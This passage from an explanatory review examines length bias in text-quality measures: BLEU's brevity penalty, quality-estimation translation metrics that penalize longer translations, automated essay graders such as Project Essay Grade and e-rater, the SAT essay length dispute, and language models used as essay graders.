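BLEU is this penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions. For the four-word fragment, the penalty is exp(1 − 10/4) = 0.22, so its score falls from 1.00 to 0.22. The paper's worked example is more typical, with precisions of 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20 and a geometric mean of 0.42. If the translations had 900 words and the references 1,000, the penalty would be 0.89 and BLEU would be 0.37.

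BLEU needs no separate penalty for long translations because unmatched words already lower precision. Adding 10% more words without new matches reduces single-word precision by about 9%, while for translations that are 10% too short, the brevity penalty lowers the score by about 11%. BLEU therefore favors translations close to the reference length. However, it compares total lengths over the whole test set, so a translation that leaves out half a sentence can escape the brevity penalty if others run long.

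Sun and colleagues considered but rejected a similar penalty for summaries because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length. The assumption is easier to defend in translation, where the source determines most of the content.

### Translation metrics that score long texts lower

Newer translation metrics are trained to predict human ratings, much as reward models are. Quality-estimation (QE) metrics score a translation against its source, without a reference translation. Developers use them to filter training data and choose among candidate translations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Penalizing Length* that QE metrics tend to give longer translations lower scores, even when the translations are error-free.

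The reason starts with how people rate translations under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the scheme behind many of these scores. Annotators mark each error and add up the penalties. A major error counts five times as much as a minor one (20 points versus 4 on the paper's 100-point scale). A longer text has more room for errors, and its correct parts don't offset the penalties.

Zhang and colleagues took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treat as error-free. They used the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, and scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on. Keeping the original order makes the text coherent, and each step adds only correct content. They tested two trained metrics, Google's MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, and two ways of prompting Google's Gemini models to list errors. The ranges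 show how much the average score fell across the ten languages.

| Metric | Points lost between one segment and five |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 with examples (AutoMQM) | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 to 8.5 |

MetricX-24 QE gave the five-segment text a lower score than the first segment alone in 80% of 472 documents. Adding four correct segments lowered a translation's score by the same amount as one or two minor errors.

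The result depends on the translations being almost free of errors. Minor errors in about one in ten added segments would explain a drop of 1.7 points, and that error rate is possible even in professional work. A drop of 8.5 points would require a minor error in every second segment. Translation errors could therefore explain the smallest drops but are unlikely to explain the largest.

For one metric, MetricX-24 QE, a deliberate major error in the first segment made the score vary less as correct segments followed, presumably because the error outweighed the effect of length. A minor error made little difference.

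A second test compared two translations of the same source. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to rephrase reference translations, then used a reference-based version of MetricX to select two good candidates with similar scores. They kept a pair only if two bilingual raters agreed that the quality was unchanged. The table shows how often each QE metric gave the shorter translation a higher score, averaged over ten languages.

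| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

The paper overstates this result by calling it a consistent preference for shorter translations. With roughly 800 to 900 pairs in each direction, each average has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so only the averages of 56.0% and 60.4% differ clearly from 50%. Results for individual languages vary more. CometKiwi chose the shorter English translation in 76% of pairs from Japanese and 67% from Korean, but MetricX-24 QE chose the shorter one in only 44% of pairs from Chinese.

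The two tests matter for different uses, as do pooled and within-prompt correlations. Filtering with a fixed threshold would discard good long passages more often than good short ones. The bias is weaker when a metric is used to choose among candidate translations of one source, where it depends on the metric and the language.

### Training on errors per word

Zhang and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. Errors accumulate as segments get longer, so perfect scores become increasingly rare. A metric can therefore lower its training loss by predicting errors from length alone. Larger models also showed the bias. For translation from English, the preference for the shorter translation was 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% across three sizes of MetricX-24, from smallest to largest.

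To test the explanation, they trained a version of MetricX to predict error density, the error score divided by the segment's length. In the human ratings, density hardly changes with length, so length no longer helps the metric predict its target. Multiplying the prediction by the length recovers an ordinary error score. With this change, scores fell less for texts of more than three segments, and the predicted densities had nearly the same distribution at every length.

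Density training cannot remove the bias completely. If the metric predicts 0.002 error points per token for a flawless text, multiplying by length gives 0.2 points at 100 tokens and 1.0 at 500. Someone comparing texts of very different lengths could compare densities instead of totals, although a single serious error would then count for less in a longer text.

Access to a reference also weakened the length effect but did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference indicates how long a good translation should be.

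### How the construction of a metric sets the direction of its bias

For metrics with a simple formula, one can predict the direction by asking what happens to the score when a text gets longer.

| Construction | Effect of more text | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | can add matches, cannot lose any | favors long texts |
| Clipped precision alone | adds mismatches once the safe phrases run out | favors short texts |
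| F1 | helps while new matches exceed half the current F1 | favors a middle length |
| BLEU | reduces the brevity penalty up to the reference length, then tends to lower precision | favors the reference length |
| Sum of errors | can add errors, earns no credit | favors short texts |

A rubric that awards points for each criterion an answer meets works like recall, so it tends to favor longer answers. Subtracting points for mistakes can offset this tendency, but how much depends on the number of points each item carries.

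A trained metric's length bias depends on its training data as well as its formula. MetricX-24 QE learned its length penalty from summed error scores, while reward models have learned both to favor and to penalize length from preference pairs. BERTScore's penalty on shuffled summaries would also have been hard to predict from its basic design.

The direction of an LLM judge's length bias may depend on the task in its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave longer translations lower scores when Zhang and colleagues asked it to list errors, but in *Judging the Judges* it favored the longer of two answers when asked to choose the better one. The texts also differed, so the instruction may not be the only cause. A developer who changes a judge's prompt from choosing the better answer to listing errors should repeat the length tests, because a correction fitted to the old prompt could make the bias worse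 under the new one.

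## Essay length in human and automated essay scores

Programs have graded student essays since the 1960s, and critics have long suspected that they mostly reward length. One can test this by correlating word count with human raters' scores, to see how well length alone predicts them, and then measuring how much the program's score adds to that prediction.

### What a grader adds beyond word count

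The partial correlation shows how closely two graders agree once the part of each score that length predicts has been removed. Let r_HM be the correlation between the human and machine scores, r_HL the correlation between the human score and word count, and r_ML the correlation between the machine score and word count. Then

partial correlation = (r_HM − r_HL × r_ML) / √[(1 − r_HL²)(1 − r_ML²)]

Suppose word count correlates with the human score at 0.60, so length alone explains 36% of the variation in human scores. Suppose also that the scores from two programs each correlate with the human score at 0.60.

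| Program | Correlation with word count | Partial correlation with human score | Variation explained with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 45% |
| B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 37% |

For program A, the calculation is (0.60 − 0.36) / 0.64. Program B does little more than count words, although both programs seem to agree with the raters equally well. Running the same calculation on two human raters gives a realistic target for a program.

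The partial correlation does not measure how strongly a program rewards length. If a developer added 0.01 points per word to A's scores, A's partial correlation would still be 0.38, because the calculation removes anything proportional to length. The tester therefore needs to report r_ML as well.

### Page's essay grader

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. As Page explains in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, the computer could not measure qualities such as apt word choice, so it counted things that tend to accompany them. He called these counts proxes, short for approximations. Clerical workers typed 272 school essays onto punched cards, the program took 30 measurements of each, and a regression found the weights that best predicted four teachers' ratings of overall quality. These are some of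 the measurements:

| Measurement | Correlation with ratings | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Length alone explained about 10% of the variation in ratings, while all 30 measurements together explained about 50%. Length still had the largest weight of the 30. If two essays matched on the other 29 measurements but one had one standard deviation more words, the program predicted a rating 0.32 standard deviations higher for the longer essay.

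Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. The correlations among the computer and four human judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he considered the five practically indistinguishable. But such agreement does not show that a program assesses the same qualities as human graders. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman quotes test developers Attali and Burstein, who conceded in 2006 that scoring by length alone could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another.

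### How length enters e-rater

Attali and Burstein worked on e-rater, the scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS also runs the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) examined how much better e-rater predicted human readers' scores on TOEFL essays than length alone did. The 1999 version improved little on length. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of the vocabulary. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the study also found that human raters responded to features of the writing that the program missed.

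Chodorow and Burstein also tested whether length explained why native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese received different scores. Human readers and the 2001 version showed the same pattern of differences between the groups even after controlling for length, so length does not fully explain them.

A program can reward length without having a feature called length. Perelman describes how a later version, e-rater 2.0, measured organization by the number of elements in an essay, such as main points and a conclusion, and development by the average number of words in each. Multiplying the two gives

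number of elements × average words per element = total words in those elements

An essay with five elements of 60 words each has 300 words. According to Perelman, ETS researchers found in 2008 that both features correlated so strongly with word count that word count could replace them.

The weights given to essay features also affect how strongly automated scores correlate with length. A regression fitted to human scores gives a large weight to any feature that predicts those scores well, whether or not it describes good writing. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) tested a version of e-rater that weighted the features equally. Its scores were just as reliable and had a significantly lower correlation with length.

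### The dispute over the SAT essay

In March 2005 the SAT, the admissions test used by many American colleges, added a 25-minute essay, which two readers each gave up to 6 points. Perelman, then a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, examined more than 50 sample essays published by the College Board, which owns the test. He told Salon, in *Testing, testing* (2005), that length alone could predict the score over 90% of the time. He also guessed the scores of ten essays from their length, without reading them, and got all ten right. The Columbia Journalism Review repeats his figures from the *New York Times*: the shortest essays, typically 100 words, got a 1 and the longest, about 400 words, got a 6.

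In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw studied 2,820 essays from the first three administrations of the test. The correlation between word count and score was 0.62, so length explained 39% of the variation in scores. Across six essay topics, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. They concluded that the relationship was not nearly as strong as Perelman had claimed, and gave the example of a 220-word essay that scored 11.

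The two sets of figures are largely compatible. In the College Board's data, each additional point went with about 30 more words. A straight line fitted to these data predicts about 140 words for an essay with the lowest score and about 435 for one with the highest, close to Perelman's 100 and 400. But most real essays score near the average of 7.1, while sample essays illustrate every score. With equal numbers of essays at each of six score levels, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.85. The published samples were also meant to train graders, so they were probably clearer cases than ordinary essays. Perelman described his samples accurately, but his 90% does not apply to the test as a whole. A prediction from length would be right roughly half the time on the 6-point scale, judging by the errors in the College Board's regression.

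Neither correlation shows whether the readers gave credit for length itself. One result suggests that they responded to how long an essay looked. With word count held constant, essays that reached the second page scored 7.2 on average and the others 6.5. Large handwriting can push an essay onto the second page without adding content. But the comparison assumes that scores rise linearly with word count, so it could exaggerate the effect if very short essays score even lower than that assumption predicts.

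The published correlation with the total writing score, which combines the essay with a multiple-choice section, is 0.42 for word count and 0.73 for essay score. With essay score held constant, the partial correlation between word count and the total is −0.06, so among students with the same essay score, those who wrote more did very slightly worse on the multiple-choice questions. A large bonus for empty words would tend to make the partial correlation more negative. However, skilled students may also write faster, which would make it less negative and could hide such a bonus.

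### Why length can be a fair signal in a timed test

Someone who writes 400 relevant words in 25 minutes has to find ideas, develop them and put them into sentences quickly. Kobrin and colleagues argue that developing a point of view takes a certain length, and the College Board told Salon that short essays that accomplish a great deal are rare. How much someone can write in a foreign language also reflects how easily they use it.

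If length indicates how fast someone can develop ideas, it should predict scores less well when writers have plenty of time. Perelman combined College Board data with essays he had collected at MIT to show how the share of score variation explained by length depends on the time allowed.

| Time allowed | Variation explained by length | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40% to 60% | 0.63 to 0.77 |
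| One hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

Perelman also cites untimed essays for a psychology course, with a limit of 1,250 words, where length explained only 1.7% of the variance in scores. However, the students and tasks also differed from those in the timed test. Word limits also make lengths more alike, which lowers the correlation between length and score even if graders judge in the same way. Perelman concludes that the short test is an artificial task that rewards whoever writes most. The weaker correlation when students have more time also fits the College Board's view that length reflects fluency, because fluency matters most when time is short. Perelman and the College Board differ mainly on whether an admissions test should measure fluency.

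Length becomes a weaker signal of writing quality once writers know that longer essays score higher. On the way to the SAT in May 2005, an Oregon student and her friends heard about Perelman's finding, and she told Salon that they "all tried to write as much as possible." In the College Board's data, 100 more words were associated with about 1.3 more points out of 12. If readers reward length itself, a student who adds 100 words of repetition gains about 1.3 points without writing any better. If only some students have heard the advice, the students' ranking changes too.

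### Padded and nonsense essays

Critics have tested graders with essays that look good but have little worthwhile content. WORLD's *Writes of passage* reports that Perelman coached an 18-year-old who then earned a 5 out of 6 on the SAT essay. The essay contained historical errors and sloppy reasoning, including a claim that competition with Russia had prompted Roosevelt's New Deal. According to Salon, the College Board had said that readers would not deduct points for factual errors, since the essay tests writing rather than knowledge of history. That policy doesn't explain why the essay scored so well despite its sloppy reasoning, which the scoring guide was supposed to cover.

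To test automated graders, Perelman developed BABEL, a program that generates grammatical nonsense. Its essays are about 500 words long because some scoring programs did not accept longer ones. He submitted them to ETS's online practice service for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and e-rater, ETS's scoring program, gave many of them high scores. This is possible because e-rater's features describe an essay's form, and nonsense can have long paragraphs, rare words and correct grammar.

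ETS researchers had tested a milder trick in 2014, replacing some words in essays with longer and less common ones, and found that scores rose only modestly. Perelman objected that they had replaced only 5% of the words. ETS later developed a check that flags BABEL's essays. Perelman answered that no student could run the generator during an exam, and that the check doesn't fix the underlying weakness, since students can learn to write in the same inflated style.

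BABEL shows that e-rater can give high scores to meaningless text, but it doesn't show how much length contributes, because its essays also use unusual vocabulary. A tester could separate the effects of length and vocabulary by submitting nonsense in the same style at 100, 300 and 500 words. Any rise in score would come from the added length or paragraphs, since every version is equally meaningless.

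### Human raters' own length effect

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, asked whether raters give credit for length beyond what a writer's ability explains. German and Swiss 11th graders wrote 2,389 essays in English, each within 30 minutes, and trained TOEFL raters scored them from 0 to 5. To measure proficiency, the researchers combined reading and listening tests, English grades and the students' view of their own writing. Proficiency and essay length correlated at only 0.36.

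Proficiency and background variables, such as gender and country, explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. Among students alike on the other measures, an essay 82 words longer scored about 0.3 points higher. Some of that difference may be deserved, because reading tests and grades do not fully capture the ability to argue a case, and a student with more to say will write more.

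Asking raters to score traits separately does not necessarily remove the effect of length. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays* (2008) found that raters' scores for six traits correlated highly with one another and with the overall score, largely because length affected all of them. Training may not help either. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores correlated with length slightly more strongly than novices' scores did.

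In the second study, 84 trainee teachers each rated nine essays. The researchers chose the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same scores from the trained raters. If length had no effect on the trainees, the ratings in each row of this table should be about equal.

| Trained raters' score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
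| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees preferred shorter essays, mainly when quality was low. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that trainees think of writing in a foreign language as avoiding mistakes, and a long weak essay contains more mistakes than a short one.

However, the trained raters may have been the biased ones. If they gave long essays 0.4 points too much, a long essay with a score of 3 would deserve only 2.6, and the trainees' overall preference for short essays would be correct. Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that beginners are less biased than experts. A constant bonus also doesn't explain why the gap between short and long is 0.84 points for the weakest essays and only 0.19 for the others. But each cell of the table is based on five essays, and the researchers had only 15 long essays with a score of 2 to choose from. The experiment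 shows that two groups of raters can treat length differently, but not which group is right.

### Language models as essay graders

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compares language models with human raters on three collections of essays. It reports correlations with length for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with the raters. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score. DREsS and ELLIPSE contain essays by learners of English, with separate scores for traits. The traits in ELLIPSE are mostly about language, such as grammar and vocabulary.

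| Collection | Essays | Average words | Human scores and length | Llama scores and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | 363 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 8,487 | 329 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | 428 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude from ASAP 2.0 that the model is less sensitive to verbosity than human raters and follows the rubric more strictly. This doesn't follow, because random errors in a grader's scores also lower their correlation with length. If a model's scores were human scores plus noise unrelated to length, then

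model's correlation with length = human correlation with length × correlation between model and human scores

On ASAP 2.0, the agreement statistics imply a correlation of about 0.61 between Llama's scores and the human scores. If Llama's scores were the human scores plus random noise, their correlation with essay length would be about 0.43, which is the human scores' correlation with length (0.71) multiplied by 0.61. Llama's actual correlation with length is slightly higher, at 0.47, so the fact that it is below the human 0.71 is not evidence that Llama discounts length.

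For the other two collections, the same reasoning suggests that Llama's scores were more strongly linked to length than the raters' scores were. If Llama had only reproduced the raters' scores with added noise, its correlation with length would have been lower than theirs, but it was about equal on DREsS and clearly higher on ELLIPSE. Llama might be rewarding length or something that longer essays have more of, such as developed ideas. It also graded more harshly than the raters, by about a full point on grammar in ELLIPSE, but subtracting the same amount from every score does not affect the correlation.

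On ASAP 2.0, Llama's scores have a partial correlation of about 0.44 with human scores after controlling for length. Word count alone explains 50% of the variation in human scores, and adding Llama's score raises this to about 60%, so Llama responds to qualities of the writing besides length. Even so, word count predicts the human scores better than Llama does, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.61. This may be due as much to the raters as to the model, since word count looks more accurate when raters overvalue length.

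Agreement between models and humans can be much lower on university essays. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared several models' scores with human ratings on each grading criterion. Most correlations were low and not significant, and the only exception was Claude 3.5 on originality, at 0.27. When a model agrees this little with human graders, a low correlation between its scores and essay length would mean little.

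Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Kucia and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so their figures may not hold for the strongest current graders. Even for newer models, correlations would not show whether human raters or language models reward length more. Kobrin and colleagues proposed a better test for human readers of the SAT, which is to compare scores on essays written on the same topic with the same examples, differing only in length. Giving such essays to both human raters and language models would show directly which group rewards length more.
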